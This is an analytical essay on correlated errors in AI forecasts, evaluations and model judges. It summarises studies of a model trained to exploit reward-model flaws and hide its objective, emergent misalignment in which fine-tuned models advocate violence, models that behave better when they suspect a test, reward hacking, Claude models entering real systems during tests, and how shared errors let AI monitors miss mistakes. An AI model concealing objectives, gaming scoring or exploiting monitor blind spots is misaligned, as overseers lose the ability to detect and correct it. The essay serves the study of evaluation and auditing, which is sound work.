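No published study seems to have estimated the correlation between forecasters' errors on different AI benchmarks. The nearest figures are for model performance. Epoch AI compared how models rank on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. A principal component analysis in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* shows one large component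 and a second of borderline significance.

If forecast errors were also correlated at 0.73, the effective sample size for one period could not exceed 1/0.73, or about 1.4, however many benchmarks were included. But correlated scores don't imply equally correlated errors. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises the correlations, because newer models do better on almost any task. Forecasters already expect that improvement, so it adds to their errors only if its pace surprises them. The wide range of ratios in the AI Digest survey suggests that errors are less correlated than scores, although one year of results isn't enough to measure the correlation.

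Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between the errors of human forecasters answering the same questions, as a comparison for the errors of AI forecasters. These correlations compare different people's errors, so they don't show whether someone who is wrong about mathematics benchmarks will also be wrong about programming.

In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. This is some evidence that a single belief affects several of a person's forecasts. An analyst could measure this by correlating the participants' forecasts for different benchmarks. But all participants forecast the same five benchmark results, so the correlation couldn't show how often forecasters are surprised by several benchmarks at once.

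To estimate that, an analyst would need forecasts of the same benchmarks over many years. The present record covers roughly three periods: the year to June 2022, 2022 to 2025, and 2025 to late 2026. Even these overlap, since the Olympiad result of July 2025 came from the same wave of reasoning models that Todd underestimated.

The dozen or more misses in the record therefore count as closer to three independent observations of whether forecasters usually underestimate AI progress. Three periods with errors in the same direction are weak evidence of a lasting bias, as are the polls' three presidential misses. The evidence may be even weaker because the AI Digest survey was about right on benchmarks during 2025.

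The size of the misses is stronger evidence of poor calibration than their number. A calibrated forecaster should rarely see even one result as far outside the expected range as the 2022 MATH score. That is a good reason to use wider intervals, but a weaker reason to raise every forecast of AI progress by the same amount. Simple rules are a useful benchmark for any such correction. Across all resolved questions in the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the median of their forecasts did not clearly outperform it.

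## One cause behind an AI system's failures on many evaluations

An auditor can treat an AI system's results on a set of evaluations much like a forecaster's record, with each failure counted as a missed forecast. Twenty failures may all come from one fault, just as twenty missed forecasts may all come from one wrong assumption about a war. But a forecaster's probabilities imply how many misses to expect, while an AI system usually takes a test without stating how likely it is to fail. The auditor therefore has to get the expected number of failures from elsewhere, such as from an earlier version of the same system.

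Suppose an AI model is marked wrong on dozens of questions about who holds a political office. It may have a false belief, such as that the year is still 2024. It may have a training artifact, an unintended habit or belief acquired from its training data or rewards, such as always naming the most famous candidate. Or its answers may be right and the answer key out of date. Telling the model today's date should correct the false belief but not the habit, and updating the key changes the score without changing any answer. The first two causes overlap because a model can acquire a false belief in training, though it can also get one from its instructions.

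### Many odd habits with one known source

Developers often train AI models with a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of human raters. The model in training can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained to exploit such flaws and to conceal that it was doing so. The model had dozens of strange behaviors, and the researchers knew that all of them came from one objective.

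Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3. Their training had three stages:

1. The model read synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One was that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense.
2. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that exploited 46 of the biases. They held out five others by removing every training example in which one of the five could have played a part.
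3. They trained the model not to reveal its objective under questioning. This matched the remaining bias, that reward models punish any answer that admits to such flaws.

The finished model recommended films at the end of unrelated answers, urged people to vote, and wrote that July has 31.0 days. It also exploited the five held-out biases more often after the second stage than before it. A general objective of pleasing reward models would lead to this increase, whereas training on 46 separate habits would not be expected to strengthen five others. Similarly, a forecaster's false premise can be used to predict errors on questions that nobody has checked yet.

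The held-out biases also showed that a model can acquire a similar list of habits without such an objective. In a variant of the second stage, the researchers trained the model to imitate high-scoring answers. It then exploited the trained biases more, and the held-out ones less, than it had after reading the documents alone. An auditor who tested only the trained biases could have mistaken this model for the one with the objective. The researchers suspect that their filter let through some examples in which a held-out bias could have applied but didn't, which would have taught the imitating model to avoid it.

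The model had read about all 52 biases, so Sheshadri and colleagues also tested it on new ones. They showed it news articles, one of which mentioned a preference, and then asked about something else. A model with the general objective of pleasing reward models should adopt the preference more readily if the article attributes it to a reward model than to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. In the original model, this difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. It grew only a little in the Llama version, so the evidence for a general objective is weaker there.

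In the replication, researchers also found a possible internal trace of the common source. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each associated with certain kinds of text. One feature was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films, encouraged voting or quoted a country's population in brackets. It was also active on the documents about reward models. But the researchers did not change the feature to see whether the habits stopped.

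### How auditors found the source

Marks and colleagues gave their model to four teams who knew nothing about its objective or training, and asked them to find any worrying behaviour and its cause. Three teams succeeded by examining internal features, searching the training data and looking for prompts that got around the model's concealment. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. The model's odd behaviours, such as putting chocolate in a salad dressing and decimals in a date, have no visible connection, but the connection is explicit in the training documents about reward models.

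Having the model write the user's next message instead of its own answer can get around the concealment, because training taught it to hide the biases only when responding as the assistant. With the original model, 1.2% of samples produced this way revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4% when the model continued a third-person text about "the assistant". Neither method worked on the Llama version after its concealment training was complete.

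The task was harder for AI agents. Anthropic gave the same problem to an AI investigator, which found the objective in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Internal features and searches of the training data were again the key tools.

These results may overstate how easily auditors can find an accidental cause. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and gave an AI investigator ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which fed the model many varied texts to complete, raised this to 58%. The best results exceeded 80% for models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but the tool helped much less with models that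 had learned from demonstrations. The model in Marks's experiment was trained on documents that described its objective, whereas training documents will seldom describe an accidental cause.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered a common cause by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on 6,000 new examples. Each example paired a request for Python code with an answer containing a security flaw. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

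*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls that narrow down the cause. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, so further training on code was not enough to cause it. Models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material did not become misaligned either. That code still contained flaws, so the misalignment seems to depend on whether the flaws imply a malicious assistant, which slips them into a stranger's program, or a helpful one, which provides them for a security class.

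Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that it was not limited to training on code. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on wrong answers in one of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Each set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money. The effect also appeared when the researchers trained a reasoning model only by rewarding incorrect answers, without giving it examples to copy.

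The controls show that the training data caused the failures, but not whether the data changed one thing inside the model that produced every failure or changed many things separately.

### Changing one internal feature

Wang and colleagues looked for a common internal cause in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-4o 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and measured 2.1 million features with a sparse autoencoder.
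2. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They changed each of these features in turn and measured how misaligned the answers became.
4. They kept the ten features with the strongest effect, and examined the kinds of text that activated them.

The third step uses a method called steering. At one layer of the network, the researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's internal activity:

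h′ = h + αd,

where h is the activity, d is the direction and α is the strength. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The researchers limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

The strongest feature was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any bad training data, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Changing this one feature therefore made many different failures increase or decrease together.

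One explanation is that a model learns from its first training texts to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely than an honest one to write insecure code, so when the model is later trained on examples of insecure code, strengthening that character helps it match them. This also makes the model more likely to show the character's other behaviour.

The feature's activity had already separated all the misaligned models in the study from all the aligned ones. But this correlation has at least three possible explanations: the feature may cause the failures, producing malicious text may activate the feature, or something else may cause both. Steering can distinguish the first explanation from the other two because the researchers set the feature's activity themselves. If the feature were only a symptom, changing it would not change the answers.

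Reichenbach's two actors, who fall ill on the same nights after eating at the same restaurants, illustrate the difference. An observer can record how often they are ill together and whether the food was bad, while an experimenter can make sure that the food is always good. If bad food is the common cause, each actor should then be ill on 10% of nights, and both should be ill together on 1% instead of 7.3%. If the restaurants also tended to run out of lemons on nights when the food was bad, a lemon shortage would predict illness well, but buying more lemons would not prevent it.

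AI researchers can test whether one feature of a system causes many of its failures by copying the whole system, changing that feature and asking the same questions hundreds of times. People auditing forecasts of world events can rarely do such an experiment, because they can't rerun 2022 without a war, or remove one belief from an economist's mind and leave the rest unchanged. The closest equivalent is a central bank rerunning its inflation model with the actual energy prices. This changes the forecasts while the outcomes stay fixed, and it works only for assumptions written into the model.

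### Could any strong push have done it?

Steering a network hard enough in almost any direction will change its answers, so researchers need to compare the chosen feature with others. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, while repeating the work on four openly available models. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice. The researchers steered the models with features whose descriptions seemed relevant and, for comparison, with randomly chosen features whose activity had also shifted. In three of the models, the selected features produced average misalignment rates of 2% to 5%, compared with 0.2% or less for the random ones.

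Individual features differed widely from these averages. Only about a fifth of the selected features had any such effect, and the strongest made 62% of answers misaligned in a model where fine-tuning had made at most 35% misaligned.

In two of the models, though, weakening the feature that had best produced misalignment did not reliably remove misalignment from the fine-tuned versions. A feature that can cause a set of failures may not have caused the ones observed, just as a war could ruin ten export deals without being the reason that ten particular deals failed. The stronger evidence therefore comes from the second half of the experiment, in which weakening a feature makes existing failures disappear.

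Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, ran this half with a different kind of component. Attention heads are small units that move information between words. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of one model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, and ranked 368 heads in each by how far they pushed the model towards misalignment. Three heads appeared in the top five of every copy. If the rankings were random, the expected number of such heads would be less than 0.001. The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output from the original model:

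| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads removed most of the misalignment in two copies and less than half in the third. Something other than these heads must cause the remaining failures. The test used only nine prompts.

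Another doubt is whether the persona existed before the bad training or is just a convenient description of its results. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the relevant internal directions before any misaligned model exists, again with random directions for comparison. Wang and colleagues have related evidence from training on mixtures of good and bad examples. With only 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although the evaluation detected no misalignment. Failures appeared only when at least a quarter of the health advice, or three-quarters of the code, was bad.

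### One cause or several

A common cause can involve several features. Wang and colleagues found ten that mattered, with different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts but didn't increase its factual errors, whereas a feature associated with sarcasm and satire did increase them. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful recommendations.

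The largest comparison so far supports a mixed answer. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured the change in eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. One principal component accounted for 77.5% of the variation across the behaviours. The eight behaviours were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones, compared with 7.4 when the researchers shuffled the results.

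One factor therefore explains most of the variation in how strongly the models changed, but not which behaviours changed. Many studies use the share of misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions as their only measure. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical shares. In 68% of these pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.2, on a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is the worst possible result. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a score of 0.00 on Betley's questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, a change that an auditor using only those questions would have missed.

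Other studies question how robust and how surprising the phenomenon is. Wang and colleagues found that a little training on good examples quickly reversed the misalignment, even when the examples covered a different subject. After 35 training steps, only 0.1% of answers were misaligned with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. This looked like further evidence of a single cause. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially saw an even quicker recovery, after 40 good examples, in a model trained on risky financial advice. But their good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when they made the lengths similar. Their result doesn't refute the earlier one, because it concerns a different model and dataset, but it shows how an irrelevant feature of the training data can make it look as if a common cause has been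 removed.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines whether the spread of bad behaviour is unexpected given how the original model represents different subjects. If the model already represents insecure code and malicious advice in similar ways, it treats them as one subject, even though people see them as unrelated. The evaluations would then be linked from the start, like questions about grey tin and white tin for a forecaster who treats them as one metal.

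### False beliefs and faulty tests

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be simulations. It concluded that the models had tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real. One such misreading can lead to many different harmful actions, although Anthropic could not trace the tendency to a single root cause in training.

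When the tests are faulty, there may be nothing wrong with the model. SWE-bench Verified, which appeared in the forecasts of AI progress, tests models on fixing software. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI announced in February 2026 that the test had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

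Checks that reject correct solutions lower a model's score, while problems it saw in training can raise it. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 problems by itself. The checks reject ten of its correct solutions, but it reproduces from training the solutions to ten problems it could not otherwise solve. It scores 70, which matches its ability only because the two errors cancel. A second model of equal ability that had seen none of the problems would score 60, and a developer might waste months looking for a weakness it doesn't have.

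A single fault can affect a whole set of evaluations, so their results may agree because they share the same error. If several tests take their questions from the same public websites, training a model on data from those sites can inflate all its scores. If one AI judge grades twenty safety tests and wrongly marks 5% of harmless answers as harmful, a model that gives only harmless answers will appear to fail 5% of the time on each test.

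An auditor can test whether the judge is the cause by having another judge grade the same answers. Any change in the results must then come from the grading. Domingues and colleagues cite a study in which switching judges substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment, so they averaged the results of two judges from different companies. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but not of mistakes that both judges make.

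If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, all its safety results can be too favourable. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but in only 1% of those it takes for a test. If it is suspicious in 96% of evaluations, the measured rate of misbehaviour will be

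0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% = 1.4%,

about a seventh of the real rate. Adding more evaluations of the same kind would make this figure more precise without making it more accurate, like averaging more polls that all reach too few young voters.

The 96% figure isn't evidence that suspicion changed the model's behaviour, and an experiment is again more informative than a correlation. Researchers in an Anthropic fellowship programme gave an automated auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to make its tests more convincing. In tests for reward hacking, which is gaming the way a task is scored, a measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of cheating did not change significantly. Suspicion may have had little effect on those models, or the improved tests may still have been easy to recognise as tests.

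### General ability as the ordinary explanation

The main objection to looking for a hidden fault is that when an AI model fails many evaluations, it is usually because the model is weak overall. A weak model does worse than a strong one at mathematics, programming and reading, just as a weak student gets low marks in most subjects.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured how much this explanation accounts for. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the logistic curve used earlier to show how one wrong growth rate can spoil several forecasts, but with a separate steepness for each benchmark. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They estimated ability, difficulty and steepness by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores, and fixed the scale by giving one benchmark a difficulty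 of 0 and a steepness of 1. They had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, but the benchmarks overlapped enough to allow comparisons between models that had never been tested on the same benchmark.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single scale explains an average of 81% of the variation between models. An auditor should therefore expect a set of low scores from a model with low general ability. Evidence of a specific artifact has to come from the residuals, which are the differences between the model's actual scores and the scores its general ability predicts.

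Suppose an artifact makes a model misread dates, which matters in two of five benchmarks. All five have a steepness of 2:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Weaker model (ability 1.5) | Sound model (ability 2) | Model that misreads dates | Residual, ability fitted to all five | Residual, ability fitted to the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1.0 | 73% | 88% | 88% | +6 | 0 |
| Timetables | 1.5 | 50% | 73% | 50% | −13 | −23 |
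| Physics | 2.0 | 27% | 50% | 50% | +12 | 0 |
| Contracts | 2.5 | 12% | 27% | 12% | −7 | −15 |
| Puzzles | 3.0 | 5% | 12% | 12% | +4 | 0 |

The weaker model scores lower than the sound one on every benchmark, but its residuals are all zero, so there is no sign of an artifact. The model that misreads dates fails on fewer benchmarks, but the pattern of its failures is suspicious.

The last two columns use an ability estimate based on all five scores, which the artifact lowers from 2 to 1.76. The timetable and contract scores then look less bad than they are, and the model seems unexpectedly good at physics. An auditor who already suspects that dates are the problem can avoid this by estimating ability from the other benchmarks. But choosing which benchmarks to leave out after seeing the scores carries the same risk as grouping forecasts after seeing the misses.

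Ho and colleagues found such residuals. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Google's Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one scored lower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers regard this as weak evidence that the two companies train for different strengths. A residual can therefore come from a deliberate choice as well as an accident.

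Residuals also help distinguish a fault in the model from a fault in the test. In a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, a fault in one model lowers several scores in its row. Errors in an answer key lower the scores in a column, especially for the strongest models, because the errors limit how high any model can score. A low column can also mean that different models make the same mistakes, so the auditor still has to check the key.

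Safety tests have a similar general factor. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scored 24 models on 37 behaviours and found that 95% of the correlations between behaviours were positive, with an average of 0.54. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variation and the second only 7.8%. By the formula for effective sample size, 37 behaviours with that average correlation provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. A model that fails many of these tests may simply be poorly aligned in general. Self-preservation was the exception, as models that did well on the other behaviours tended to do slightly worse on it. The smaller patterns are uncertain because the study had fewer models than behaviours.

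Removing the general factor can also hide a common cause of failures. If the testing software wrongly cuts off every answer after 100 words, the model's scores will fall on nearly all benchmarks, and the calculation will mostly count this as low ability. The best protection is to compare the model with an earlier version of itself under the same conditions. Domingues and colleagues did this by testing every model before and after fine-tuning, with separate tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

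The most misaligned model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have come from reduced competence. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much, 5.9 points, and its behaviour changed less than half as much on average. Llama-3.3-70B had the second-largest change in behaviour and lost only 1.7 points, so a loss of general ability can't be the main explanation for its failures.

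## Different AI models that make the same mistakes

Developers often use one AI model to grade another's answers, filter its training data or watch it for bad behaviour. These checks work only if the checking model is often right where the other is wrong. When both make the same mistake, they agree, so the check doesn't catch it. In a grid with a row for each model and a column for each question, these shared mistakes appear as a column full of misses.

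### How often two wrong models agree

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. The answers came from two public leaderboards:

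| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong choices were random | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The 300 students who all say that potatoes come from Ireland may not have copied from one another. The table therefore shows that models choose the same wrong options, but it doesn't show why they do.

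Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, but only by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace after the researchers accounted for accuracy and other characteristics. Accuracy mattered much more on Helm, where they estimated that two models of average accuracy choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, and two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so about 74% of the time. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them, but two separately developed models seem unlikely to match so closely.

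More accurate models may make more similar mistakes because they are converging on the same falsehoods. The similarity could also arise because better models get ordinary questions right, so more of their remaining errors are on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, and the key is wrong for 30 of them. Two models answer independently, and whenever they don't find the true answer, they pick one of the other options at random. If each finds the true answer 60% of the time, they will agree on 36% of the questions where both answers differ from the key, close to the 33% expected by chance. If each finds it 90% of the time, they will agree on 73%. Both answers then differ from the key on only about 38 questions, and on 24 of those both models gave the true answer. Agreement has doubled even though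 the models' mistakes are still independent. The agreement rate alone can't distinguish the effect of errors in the key from a real tendency to make the same mistakes.

### A judge that shares the mistake

When one model grades another, shared mistakes raise the grade. Kim and colleagues used a model's own answers as the answer key and compared the resulting scores with the true ones. The difference is

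judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(judge wrong, model right).

For example, suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right. Both are right on 55, only the model is right on 5, and both are wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on 9 of those 15, the judge gives the model 55 + 9 = 64 points, 4 too many. If they chose wrong options at random, they would agree on 5 and the score would be correct.

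A model that is better than its judge loses points instead, because the judge marks the model's correct answers wrong whenever the judge's own answer is wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects on Helm, and some judges especially inflated the scores of models from their own company. A weak judge therefore makes models look more similar in quality than they are.

The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each of which picked an AI model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random and independent. Shared error explains only part of that gap, since accurate models would also give some of the same unsuitable applicants low rankings.

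### The rate of false agreement

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, a November 2026 paper, studies a simple check in which two models judge whether the same claims are true. A false agreement occurs when both accept a false claim. For each false claim, E₁ is 1 if the first model accepts it and 0 if it doesn't, and E₂ is defined the same way for the second model. The averages of E₁ and E₂ over the false claims are the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂.

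The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both checkers accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. Therefore

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)].

If the error rates are 10% and 5%, independent checkers will both accept 0.5% of false claims. The rate can't exceed 5%, because the better checker accepts no more than that. At that maximum, the second checker makes every mistake the better one makes, and comparing them exposes nothing:

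| Error correlation | False agreement | Share of the better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5.0% | 0% |

If models become more accurate but their errors become more correlated, developers who rely on disagreement to find errors can miss a larger share of those that remain. By the same formula, two checkers with error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.2 falsely agree on 7.2% of false claims. If their error rates fall to 5% and the correlation rises to 0.6, false agreement falls to 3.1%, but each checker exposes only 38% of the other's errors, down from 64%.

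### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Calculating these rates normally requires knowing which claims are false. The paper also gives a lower bound that doesn't require this knowledge. The researchers pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, one pair consists of the claims that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A checker that accepts both claims must have accepted a false one, so if two checkers each accept both, they must have made the same mistake, whichever claim is false.

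Suppose two checkers examine 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The false-agreement rate is 10%, and the six contradictions alone show that it is at least 6%.

This method can't detect the other four mistakes because at least one checker has rejected the true claim. If both checkers say that 61 is larger than 72 and not smaller, their answers are consistent, just as they would be if 61 were larger. The problem is worst for the most consistent models, whose lower bound will be close to zero however often they are wrong together.

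The researchers tested 15 openly available models. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method detected between 30% and 78% of the false agreement in the models' answers. They also tried probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it represents a claim as true. With probes of one type, false agreement fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. These probes were more accurate than the answers, but their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the answers.

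### Pairing models from different families

A common precaution is to choose a checker from a different model family, such as Meta's Llama to check Alibaba's Qwen. In the same study, this reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 for the same type of probe, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The benefit was so small because about half of the false agreement came from p₁p₂, the term in the formula for the overlap that would occur even with independent errors. Switching to another model family reduces that part only if the new model is more accurate.

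Two of the five families contained only one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in mixed pairs, which made mixing families look worse than it was. Without them, the part of false agreement due to correlation was 4.9% within families and 3.8% between them for the first type of probe, while p₁p₂ stayed at about 5%. Mixing families therefore reduced false agreement by about one percentage point at best. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure particular pairs than to choose models by maker.

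### Nine judges with two votes

A panel of AI judges is supposed to be more reliable than a single judge because the judges' mistakes should cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. In the main test, each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, 100 people had answered the same question, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

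The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6.

Kohli also simulated independent judges with the same individual error patterns. He repeated the experiment on two similar tests, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two answers:

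| Test | Effective votes | Panel's majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (the main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Comparing the panel with the best judge is slightly unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without knowing the answers. The panel falls much further short of independent judges, and that comparison doesn't depend on identifying the best judge.

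On the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of these they chose the same wrong label. If their errors were independent, fewer than one item would be expected to fool all nine. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges, so treating a unanimous verdict as near-certain would be badly overconfident.

Kohli's simulation allowed for differences in difficulty by dividing the items into three levels, according to how much the human annotators disagreed. This explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, and using ten levels explained 13.5%. But human disagreement is an imperfect measure of how hard an item is for a model. A sentence that people find easy may be hard for every model, and the calculation would then count its difficulty as correlation between judges.

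Changing the wording of the instructions, the order of the labels or the randomness of the answers hardly affected the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456 and reduced the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Using only the best judge from each company reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

Human panels seemed more independent. Kohli estimates that ten annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tests. Given the different panel sizes, this implies average correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the models.

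The comparison favours the human annotators in two ways. Kohli had no fixed human panels, so he drew ten labels at random from the pool of answers to each item. This removes any similarity between particular people, such as two annotators who always read "some" as "not all". The annotators also supplied the answer key, so if most of them misunderstood a sentence in the same way, their mistake was counted as correct. Human judges may well be more independent than these models, but the study can't establish by how much.

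### Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes this to shared misconceptions, often caused by an attractive wrong option.

This figure isn't directly comparable with the 60% on Helm. If it is the average share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, it would be high even if the models chose at random. Two failing models choosing at random among three wrong options would average 67%, because the share is 100% when they agree and 50% when they differ. A question that only one model missed would also score 100%.

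A majority vote of all 15 models got 84.3% right, while the best model got 90.5%. Correlated errors are one reason for the gap, but the other 14 models were also weaker. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so voting beat the average model by almost ten points. The researchers' conclusion that voting doesn't help is true only for someone who already knows which model is best.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions, so the figure is not evidence of collective knowledge.

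The models' answers were most similar when the models had similar accuracy, rather than when they came from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to those of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is partly because the comparison included correct answers, and two models that are each right about 90% of the time must agree on most questions.

### Estimating quantities

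Errors can cancel more easily in estimation problems, because one model can be too high where another is too low. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the errors in 15 models' estimates in powers of ten, so an estimate ten times too high had an error of +1. They first examined teams of copies of one model. A typical model's average error on each question accounted for 90.6% of the variation in its errors, and the rest differed randomly between copies.

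Teams of 30 copies therefore typically reduced the error of a single copy by only 1.7%. If the copies' errors had been independent and balanced around the truth on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Three rounds of discussion shrank the spread of the copies' answers by 93% but left the average error on each question almost unchanged.

Different models also made similar errors, with their average errors on each question correlating at 0.83. Part of this correlation arose because all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at around two million. Forecasters who know little will produce the same pattern if they stay close to a familiar number, and their errors will correlate because they are measured against the same true values. After the researchers removed this trend, the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69, so the models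 must have had something else in common on particular questions.

Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model. But no combination was significantly better than a team of copies of its most accurate model.

### Three forecasting models and 568 questions

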